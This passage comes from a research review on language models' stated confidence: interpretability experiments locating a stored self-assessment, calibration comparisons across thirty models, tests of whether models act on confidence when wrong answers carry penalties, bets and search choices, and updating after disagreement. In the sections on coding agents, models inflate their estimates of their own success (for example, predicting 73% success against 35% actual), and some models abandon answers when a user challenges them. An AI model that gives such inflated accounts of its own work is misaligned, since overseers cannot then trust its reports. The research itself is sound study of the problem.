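| Steering | Moves confidence up or down, most at layers 21–25 | No effect | Moves confidence, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Restores about 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | No recovery | Restores nearly all of it in late layers |
| Noising | Partly disrupts the report, most at layer 25 | No effect | Partly disrupts the report after layer 30 |
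| Swapping | Moves confidence towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | No effect | Same effect at later layers |

In each experiment, the effect appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the final colon. This suggests that the model stores an assessment just after the answer and retrieves it when it chooses a confidence class.

Kumaran and colleagues traced the route by blocking attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that had the model report a digit from 0 to 9. When the final colon could not attend directly to the question and answer, about 10% of reports changed, no more than when they blocked attention to an irrelevant token. About 21% changed when the colon could not attend to the line break, and about 20% when the line break could not attend to the answer. This last effect occurred at earlier layers, so the information seems to pass from the answer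 to the line break, and then to the final colon.

The line break carried much of the information from the answer's last token, but not all of it. With the full prompt, blocking every later token from reading that last token changed 50% of reports. Blocking every later token except the line break changed 20%. The researchers describe storage and retrieval as the dominant pathway, but allow for others.

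It is also less certain that the assessment forms automatically as the model writes. The model was rereading its answer, in a prompt that began by introducing it as an answer the model had given earlier. Kumaran and colleagues argue that rereading an answer produces the same activations as writing it. This holds only if all the preceding text is the same, but the prompt that originally produced the answers opened differently, with the confidence instructions. The experiments do show that the assessment exists before the model reaches the request in the second prompt.

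### What the signal contains

Token probabilities explain only a small part of the variation in stated confidence, which suggests that it is not just a readout of fluency. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their mean, their minimum and the value for the first token. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

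They also tried steering, patching and noising at the position from which the model produces the first token of its answer. None of these affected stated confidence, although that position helps determine the answer. Both results favour a second-order account, but the extra information did not make stated confidence more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Some of the further 38% may therefore be bias, such as a preference for familiar-sounding answers.

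The explanation based on human speech could also be partly right. The stored signal might be an estimate of how sure a person would sound after giving that answer, and the interventions can't distinguish this from an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

The line break played the same role when Gemma gave percentages, solved mathematics problems or answered multiple-choice questions, and also in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping worked, but noising the line break had no effect. The chain of thought also contained information about confidence, especially in its last token, so the model could apparently retrieve it from there. Kumaran and colleagues did not test prompts that tell a model to sound certain or uncertain, so it is unclear whether an expert persona, which raised stated confidence in Xu and colleagues' experiments,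 changes the model's stored assessment or only the confidence it states.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the information a model has about its accuracy with the information that determines its stated confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured accuracy by having the model answer each question 50 times, and fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80 across groups of questions. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it had to rate a question without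 solving it.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and moving along that direction raises the probe's prediction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine similarity between the directions of the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

The two probes were about as unrelated as directions picked by chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar got a similar result with ten directions for each quantity. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, a confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The two quantities were still somewhat related, since the best-matched combinations of directions had a correlation of up to 0.40.

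This is compatible with the finding of a stored assessment. Miao and Ungar asked for a forecast before the model answered, while Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence in an answer the model had already written. A model might forecast badly and still judge a finished answer reasonably well.

Miao and Ungar also measured a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence questions from those for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. The two directions were somewhat aligned when the model was asked only for its confidence, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, but opposed when it was asked for both a rating and a solution, reaching −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to interference from problem-solving. But the model was instructed to give its rating first, and the activations came from the end of the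 prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The change therefore came from the instructions or from internal preparation for solving the problem.

They then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's reports. For each question, they steered the activations until the average stated confidence was close to the probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. But the probe had been trained on marked answers, and the steering only turned its prediction into a stated number, so displaying the prediction directly should work about as well. The experiment shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but not that the model could use this information in its reports without help.

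### Components that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence when it is wrong. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered each question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers prepared a second prompt that was identical except that it contained the correct answer.

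Researchers measured how far the model leaned towards high or low confidence by comparing the scores it gave to the first tokens of high numbers (70 to 99) and low numbers (0 to 30). They then selected cases in which the model favoured its own mistake over the truth, so that inserting the correct answer sharply lowered its confidence. They compared activations under the two prompts to estimate how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference.

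A small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. Qwen has about 528,000 such connections, and keeping only the 3,000 most important preserved at least 70% of the effect. Removing those connections from either model reduced its leaning towards high confidence by 74% to 79%. The most influential components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues found that these components responded to the model's answer mostly regardless of whether it was correct, so they seem to raise confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones.

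The researchers then steered ten of these components away from high confidence on all the questions, including ones the model had answered correctly. On questions about facts of varying popularity, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions. Much of the improvement may come from lower stated confidence overall. If overconfidence produced Llama's original ECE of 0.570, the model was right at most 43% of the time, so lowering its stated confidence on every question would greatly reduce ECE.

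Stronger steering brought Llama's average confidence closer to its accuracy but probably made its confidence reports worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. From one steering strength to the next, its ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161.

Zhao and colleagues found the inflation at the last token before the report, so a model may form a reasonable assessment after its answer and then inflate it when producing the number. This is still a conjecture because it combines experiments on different models. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers some support. In Llama 3 8B, calibration training moved many wrong answers from high to low confidence, mainly by changing how the late layers turned activations into a stated confidence level.

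### A comparison across thirty models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch on a broader scale. The researchers tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, with up to 200 questions each. Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that rating with the probability the model gave to the chosen option.

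Across individual questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probability was only 0.135, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Comparing averages for each combination of model, task and prompt gave a much stronger correlation of 0.483. A model may therefore state higher confidence on tasks where its token probabilities are higher overall, while its stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers within a task have high probabilities.

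The researchers also compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions.

| | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated confidence and token probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Instruction training made stated confidence less accurate, as measured by ECE, but did not clearly change its correlation with token probabilities. Only the difference in ECE was statistically significant.

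For two tasks with free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy instead of token probability. They sampled five replies, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the replies were spread across the groups. Like sampling confidence, semantic entropy reflects how much the model's answers agree, but it also weights each group by the probability of its replies. Stated confidence followed semantic entropy more closely on trivia questions than on questions about a passage in a conversation, where acceptable answers vary more.

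Criticism, approval and irrelevant text placed before the task raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link with token probability. Telling models to reflect the probabilities in their final layer did not significantly help, so they apparently couldn't access those probabilities on request.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many different internal states produce the same number. Models that used a wider range of numbers tended to preserve more of the order of their token probabilities, although the numbers were often further off. Stated confidence near the maximum loses most of this information. Distortion may not explain all of the weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability, however. If stated confidence comes from a separate assessment, as the experiments on Gemma suggest, it could reflect that assessment accurately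 and still differ from token probability.

### What follows for open and closed models

These findings suggest only that a model can contain a useful signal about its own accuracy and still report its confidence badly. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from activations at positions where changing those activations had no effect on the confidence the model reported.

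Some inaccurate confidence reports are easy to correct after the model gives them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) adjusted the stated confidence of four models to match their accuracy on a separate set of questions. ECE fell from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032, so much of the error in those models was in the scale of the numbers. Like temperature scaling, though, this adjustment can't distinguish between answers that have the same stated confidence.

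All the experiments that changed activations used open models, because they require access to a model's internals. The models in the experiments described here had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and most answered without a long chain of thought. The general pattern may carry over to closed models, since evidence of a stored assessment appeared in models from three developers. The particular layers, components and directions probably won't, since they already differ between small open models. Results from Magistral suggest that long reasoning spreads confidence information over many more tokens, so a single line break may matter less in current reasoning models.

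Tests of closed models can show how useful a model's stated confidence is, but not how the model produced it. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and chose the answer with the most votes. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%. In a small study by Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence also ranked its trivia answers well. Neither result shows whether the model stored an assessment after answering or judged the answer only when asked. Settling that would require the developer to run the experiments or give outside researchers the access to run them.

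## Whether models act on their confidence when errors, bets and searches have a price

Whether 70% confidence is enough to answer a question depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores zero. A model with confidence c can expect to gain c points from the chance of being right and lose (1 − c)λ from the chance of being wrong, so answering is worthwhile if

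c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0

Collecting the terms in c gives c(1 + λ) ≥ λ, and therefore

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

If λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. At 70% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so the model should answer. If λ is 10, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. The expected score at 70% confidence is then 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points, so the model should abstain. At λ = 100, the threshold is about 99%. Training with a Brier-based reward can make stated confidence more accurate, but it doesn't train a model to answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

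*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026) introduced a test called RiskEval and two measures of how well a model follows the rule. Policy consistency is the share of its decisions that match the rule, given its stated confidence c and the known penalty λ. Regret is the expected number of points lost by not making the better choice. It is zero if the decision follows the rule and (1 + λ) × |c − λ/(1 + λ)| if it doesn't. Because regret grows with the penalty, normalised regret divides it by 1 + λ. For a decision that breaks the rule, this leaves the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold, λ/(1 + λ).

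In the example with λ = 10, a model that answers at 70% confidence loses an expected 2.3 points compared with abstaining. Its normalised regret is 2.3 ÷ 11, or 0.21, which is the difference between 70% and the 91% threshold. A model that answers at 90% confidence also breaks the rule, and policy consistency counts the two mistakes equally, but its normalised regret is below 0.01.

Both measures assume the stated confidence is accurate, so a model that states 100% confidence every time and always answers has perfect policy consistency and no regret, even if most of its answers are wrong.

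### Penalties that barely change behaviour

RiskEval covered ten models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek V3.2 with and without reasoning. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt included the scoring rule, with a penalty of up to 100 points, and asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. The model had to work out the threshold itself.

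Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. Their policy consistency was high at penalties of up to 5, where answering is often the right choice, but fell sharply on the two harder sets at penalties of 10 or more. On Humanity's Last Exam, average consistency ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

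Gemini's higher policy consistency does not show better judgement. Its stated confidence averaged 85%, with an ECE of 0.73, so following the rule often meant answering questions that it got wrong. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged only 51%, but it still answered, which is why its policy consistency was just 19%. Its lower confidence gave it more opportunities than Gemini to act against the confidence it stated.

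A second version of the prompt included instructions to use confidence when deciding, and to abstain if it was too low to risk the penalty. Abstention, regret and policy consistency barely changed, so unclear instructions are unlikely to be the main reason for the models' behavior. Both versions also included a request for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged the models to answer instead of abstaining.

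### Bets on forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found similar inconsistencies without penalizing wrong answers. They use the term "action–belief gap" for the difference between what a model does and what would be rational given its own confidence. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) in three settings, starting with bets.

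Each model first answered 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus by giving its confidence that an event would happen. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured this confidence both as a stated probability and as a token probability. In a separate prompt, the model had $100 to bet on the same question at odds the researchers supplied.

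The best bet depends on the goal. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 45%. To maximise its average winnings, which the researchers call linear utility, it should bet the whole $100 on Yes, because Yes is underpriced. Logarithmic utility gives more weight to avoiding large losses. For a belief p above the market probability m, the best stake is then a fraction

(p − m)/(1 − m)

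of the money, known as the Kelly criterion. Here that is 0.25/0.55, or about $45.

To check that the models could do this, Pal and colleagues first had them bet on a fair coin at market prices that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. Six of the seven models always chose the underpriced side, while Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of its four tests. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount.

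The models did much worse on the Metaculus questions. No model bet on the side its confidence favoured in more than 79% of cases, whichever goal the prompt set and however the researchers measured confidence. Some models, including the GPT models, often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than not betting would have been.

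The direction of the models' bets was very similar under the two goals, with a correlation of about 90%, so they were not choosing sides at random. A model may have acted on a fairly stable estimate that differed from the one it had reported. Seeing the market odds could have changed its estimate, but that would explain only some of the mismatches between bets and reported estimates. A model that moves from 70% towards a market probability of 45% should bet less on Yes, but it has no reason to bet on No. If its original estimate was 46%, a tiny change could reverse the bet, so some of the mismatches may come from estimates that were already close to the market's.

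### Searches and challenges

In the second setting, Pal and colleagues gave each model 400 trivia questions and a search tool. The prompt said that the tool gave reliably correct answers and that the model should use it only if unsure. In a separate conversation, they had measured the model's confidence in its own answer.

With explicit costs, there would be a threshold for searching too. Suppose a search costs k points and always leads to the right answer. Searching then earns 1 − k, while answering directly earns c − (1 − c)λ on average, so searching is better if

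(1 − c)(1 + λ) > k

If a wrong answer loses one point and a search costs 0.2, the model should search whenever its confidence is below 90%.

Pal and colleagues did not set such a cost, so searching every time would have been the best way to maximize accuracy. They told models to search only if unsure, but did not specify how unsure. They therefore tested only whether models searched more often when they were less confident. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation between confidence and the share of questions answered without a search. A score of 1 means this share rises from each group to the next as confidence increases, and 0 means there is no such trend.

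Most scores were positive but well below 1, and those for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token-probability confidence were close to zero. Models sometimes failed to search even when their confidence was near zero. This is a clearer fault than a badly placed threshold, because confidence that low counts as "unsure" under any definition.

In the third setting, the researchers replied to a model's answer with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model changed its answer. They used the same kind of score, so a model scores 1 if it keeps answers more often the more confident it is in them. The questions covered obscure facts, graduate-level science, school mathematics and the output of short programs.

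| Model | Score using token-probability confidence | Score using sampling confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, scored lower than Gemma 2 9B. Llama's two scores differed greatly depending on how its confidence was measured. These scores are averages, and results also varied widely between subjects. Using token probabilities, Llama scored 0.99 on mathematics and −0.89 on obscure facts, where it tended to keep the answers it was less sure of.

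This third setting did not test stated confidence directly. But when the system prompt told the three open models to end their replies with a percentage, their average score rose by 0.19 using sampling confidence and by only 0.01 using token probabilities. Telling the models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the rest raised these scores by 0.12 and 0.06, respectively. Prompts can narrow the gap in some settings, although a similar instruction had little effect in RiskEval.

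### Calibration does not predict consistency

Pal and colleagues ranked the models by calibration and by how consistently they acted. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.17, ranging from −0.46 to 0.69 across combinations of setting and confidence measure. Consistency was more closely related to task performance, with an average correlation of 0.51. Each comparison involved at most seven models, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but they give little reason to use calibration as a substitute for testing behaviour.

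Pal and colleagues also found that stated and sampling confidence had similar ECEs, 0.127 and 0.117, but different average consistency scores, 0.36 and 0.61. The difference in consistency could come from the tasks rather than the measures, because they tested stated confidence on bets and searches but used sampling confidence only for user challenges.

They offer two explanations for the gap between confidence and action. The confidence measures may fail to capture the belief a model acts on, or the model may have no single belief it carries from one prompt to another. They think both probably contribute, but their experiments can't separate the two.

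### Agents that accept or decline tasks

An AI agent has to decide whether to take on a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A working program earned $1, a faulty one cost $1 and declining earned nothing. This is the rule with λ = 1, so to maximise its average profit, a model should accept at 50% confidence or more.

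Each model saw nine contracts in a row, and for each one it gave a probability of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether the program worked. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. They ran 512 sequences with Llama, GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and turned off extended reasoning so that the models could not solve the task before giving an estimate.

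All the models remained overconfident even after repeated failures, but some learned to accept fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of those it saw, and its profits rose. The improvement came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since it became no better at predicting which programs it could write. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices and made almost no profit.

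Unlike Pal and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues found that decisions followed stated confidence closely. They concluded that the models were approximately rational given their own estimates, and that poor choices came from estimates that were too high. Their test was fairly lenient. For each level of past profit, they found the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts a model had accepted from those it had declined, then counted how many decisions fitted it. A model passes if it uses any threshold consistently, even one far from 50%. A model that accepts nearly everything also passes easily.

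They found thresholds generally above 50%, which they interpret as risk aversion. For example, a model that accepts a contract only at 70% confidence or more acts as if losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. The model's instructions to decline any contract it was not confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence could also explain this caution.

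Each model wrote its probability and then its decision on the same line. This format may have helped keep decisions consistent with confidence, because the model could base its decision on the number it had just written. Pal and colleagues used separate conversations, and in RiskEval the prompt mentioned the answer before the confidence. No experiment described here varied only the order, so this explanation is untested.

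Even an agent that follows the rule exactly will make bad choices if its estimates are too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 100 demanding software tasks that took up to about 15 minutes each. One agent worked on the task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated its chance of success before the work began, while it was under way or after it was finished. These are the figures for estimates made after the work was finished:

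| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Kaddour and colleagues' figures can be used to work out how a rule for accepting programs would perform, although their agents did not accept or decline anything. If accepting a faulty program does about 2.3 times as much harm as accepting a working one does good, the best rule is to accept a program when its estimated chance of working is at least 70%. Across the three models, 72% of the estimates for programs that failed were at least that high, so the rule would have accepted most of the faulty programs. The share fell to 45% when the prompt told the second agent to look for bugs first.

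The estimates were too high and barely separated success from failure. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01. But its AUROC was only 0.58, so calibrated estimates would mostly stay fairly close to its overall success rate of 35%, and a rule with a 70% threshold would reject nearly everything. Estimates made before the work began separated success from failure slightly better for all three models, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

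An agent may also have to decide whether to continue a task. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, while its actual success rate was 27%. The estimate fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so a rule that stopped work when it became too low would have stopped many attempts that went on to succeed. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself for an estimate after every step. They found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more confident as they worked, including on tasks they eventually failed.

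### How confidence can guide abstention and still ignore the stakes

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 27B mostly abstained when its confidence was low. With no threshold in the prompt, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 39%. This result and RiskEval's finding that models did not act on their uncertainty when penalties were high can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

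If a model answers whenever its confidence is at least 39%, whatever the penalty, its confidence predicts perfectly whether it will answer. The AUROC is 1 because every answer it gives has higher confidence than every answer it withholds. But that threshold is right only if the penalty for a mistake is about 0.64 points. With a penalty of 10, the model should abstain below 91% confidence, but it would still answer between 39% and 91%.

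An experiment with fixed stakes can't show whether a model adjusts its confidence threshold when the stakes change. The contracts always paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so they showed that models could use a consistent threshold but not that they would raise it if failure cost more. The search and challenge experiments also tested only whether confidence put the model's choices in the right order.

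Models don't adjust the threshold, possibly because they have to answer the question, judge their confidence and weigh the payoffs all at once. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In an extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could only lose by answering. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused 6% to 42% of the time. Offered a plain gamble with the same payoffs instead, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could weigh the payoffs, but often failed to while answering a question.

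Wu and colleagues then used three separate prompts to have the model answer, state its confidence and decide whether to submit the answer. The table shows average points per science question when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight, which makes the confidence threshold for submitting 89%.

| Model | One prompt with the payoffs | Three separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.21 | −0.05 |
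| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.50 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.72 | −2.13 |
| o3-mini | −1.74 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.41 | −0.23 |

Listing the same three steps in a single prompt did not reliably help, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also needed separate prompts. With separate prompts, the models more often calculated the expected value of answering. They also tended to be more accurate and better calibrated, so better decisions may explain only part of the gain. Every score in the table is still below zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. When the payoffs favoured guessing, separate prompts lowered the average score because the models still refused some questions.

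A developer could make the model's decision easier by telling it how confident it must be to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the Gemma model abstained more as this stated threshold rose, although it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds as much weight as the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes tests in which Kalai and colleagues stated both the threshold and the scoring rule. Four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% they all scored worse than if they had always abstained.

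These results suggest that models follow a stated threshold more easily than one they must derive from a penalty. The evidence is indirect, because the tests with stated thresholds used different models, questions and prompts from those in RiskEval. A direct test would give the same model the same questions twice, once with "a wrong answer loses nine points" and once with "answer only if you are at least 90% sure".

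Moon's own experiments show that stating a threshold does not always make models follow it. Moon tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given threshold. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention at the 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

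Some models also declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. One version of a model did this on up to 40% of the questions. Under the prompt without the extra line, answers were only about six percentage points more likely to be submitted when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

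Poor confidence estimates can't explain all of this. In another test, Moon showed the models a proposed answer, told them the probability that it was correct and had them choose whether to give it. Although they had both the probability and the threshold, they scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The frontier results suggest that larger models may do better, but a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is weighing the stakes, because it may be responding to the words "I abstain". Changing only the threshold in the prompt would test this.

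### Applying the rule outside the model

Software can apply the threshold for the model by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tried this on the confidence reports from RiskEval. The table gives results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are average points divided by 1 + λ, which keeps the largest penalties from dominating.

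| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The outside rule improved the scores of all ten models on this exam, and GPT-5-nano gained the most. The stated confidences therefore contained information that the models had not used. But even with the rule, every model scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came close to zero because its confidence was usually low enough for the rule to withhold the answer. Its result shows that the rule can prevent large losses, but not that it can identify which answers are worth giving.

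The rule also can't correct overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost heavily because many of its wrong answers came with confidence above the threshold. GPT-5-nano was underconfident on the school mathematics problems, where it did well but stated an average confidence of only about 81%. At high penalties the rule withheld so many right answers that the model's score fell slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002. The other models gained a little on those problems, where there were few mistakes to prevent.

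On GPQA Diamond, the rule raised Gemini 3 Flash's score at high penalties from −0.063 to 0.007, slightly better than abstaining from every question. The gain is larger than it looks, because answering every question correctly scores only 1/11, or about 0.09, when the penalty is 10.

Developers can improve a model's confidence estimates before applying a threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) kept Qwen3-14B's answers fixed and compared two ways of deciding which to release. The first used the probability the model gave to its own answer being true, adjusted to match its accuracy on 500 marked trivia questions. The second used a copy of the model they had trained on marked answers to judge whether an answer was correct. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the trained copy released answers to 30.9% of new trivia questions,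 compared with 20.2% for the first method. The share of released answers that were wrong was 14.5% with the trained copy and 23.0% with the first method.

Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model to make the decision itself, with rewards that depended on the threshold. None of the changes they tested consistently improved results, although their training budget was small.

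The trained judge worked less well on a different set of factual questions, where it still beat the filter but scored worse than always abstaining. Moon found a similar problem with an outside threshold for the small open models. When Moon adjusted confidences using one set of trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to another, the outside rule at a 75% threshold did worse than the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line. A developer using an outside rule therefore needs marked answers to the kind of questions users will ask.

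## How far confidence should fall when someone disagrees, and how far it does

A model's confidence can change during a conversation, and sometimes it should, because a person who disagrees may have information the model lacks. Pal and colleagues had a user challenge models' answers and checked whether the models kept the ones they were most confident in, but not how much the models' confidence should have fallen. The right amount depends on how confident the model was and how reliable the other party is.

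Suppose a model has to choose between A and B and is 80% sure of B. An adviser who is right 70% of the time then picks A. If B is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is right, the adviser has answered correctly, which happens 70% of the time. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the model's original confidence:

P(B is right, given that the adviser says A) = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

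Confidence in B should fall from 80% to about 63%, so the model should still answer B. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

If the adviser had picked B instead, the same calculation would have raised the model's confidence to 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 90%. Disagreement lowers confidence by 17 points, while agreement raises it by only 10, even though the adviser is equally reliable in both cases. So a model whose confidence changes more after disagreement than after agreement is not necessarily biased.

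A bare "Are you sure?" gives the model much less information. It is evidence of a mistake only if the person asks it more often after wrong answers than after right ones. If the person asks equally often after both, confidence should stay at 80%. If they ask twice as often after wrong answers, the odds on B fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and confidence should fall to 67%. The question may also lead the model to check its work and find a mistake, which should lower its confidence even if the question alone would not.

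### Advice of known accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B with this benchmark in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). For each question, Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and it was right about three-quarters of the time.

A second prompt then described another language model and gave its accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser and chose its answers. It agreed with Gemma, disagreed, or gave no information, in which case "xx" replaced its answer. The prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and then asked for a final answer. Gemma went through 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma had no record of its choice, but the researchers still knew how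 confident it had been. This is impossible with human subjects, because they remember what they chose.

Averaged over all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Most changes followed opposing advice, after which Gemma switched 39.2% of the time with its answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. It never switched after neutral or agreeing advice when its answer was visible. When its answer was hidden, it switched on roughly 12% of questions after neutral advice, which reflects the ordinary variation in its replies.

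The researchers also used Bayes' rule to calculate what Gemma's final confidence in its first answer should have been, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between this figure and Gemma's actual final confidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 21 too high |
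| Agrees | 5 too high | 9 too high |
| Disagrees | 30 too low | 9 too high |

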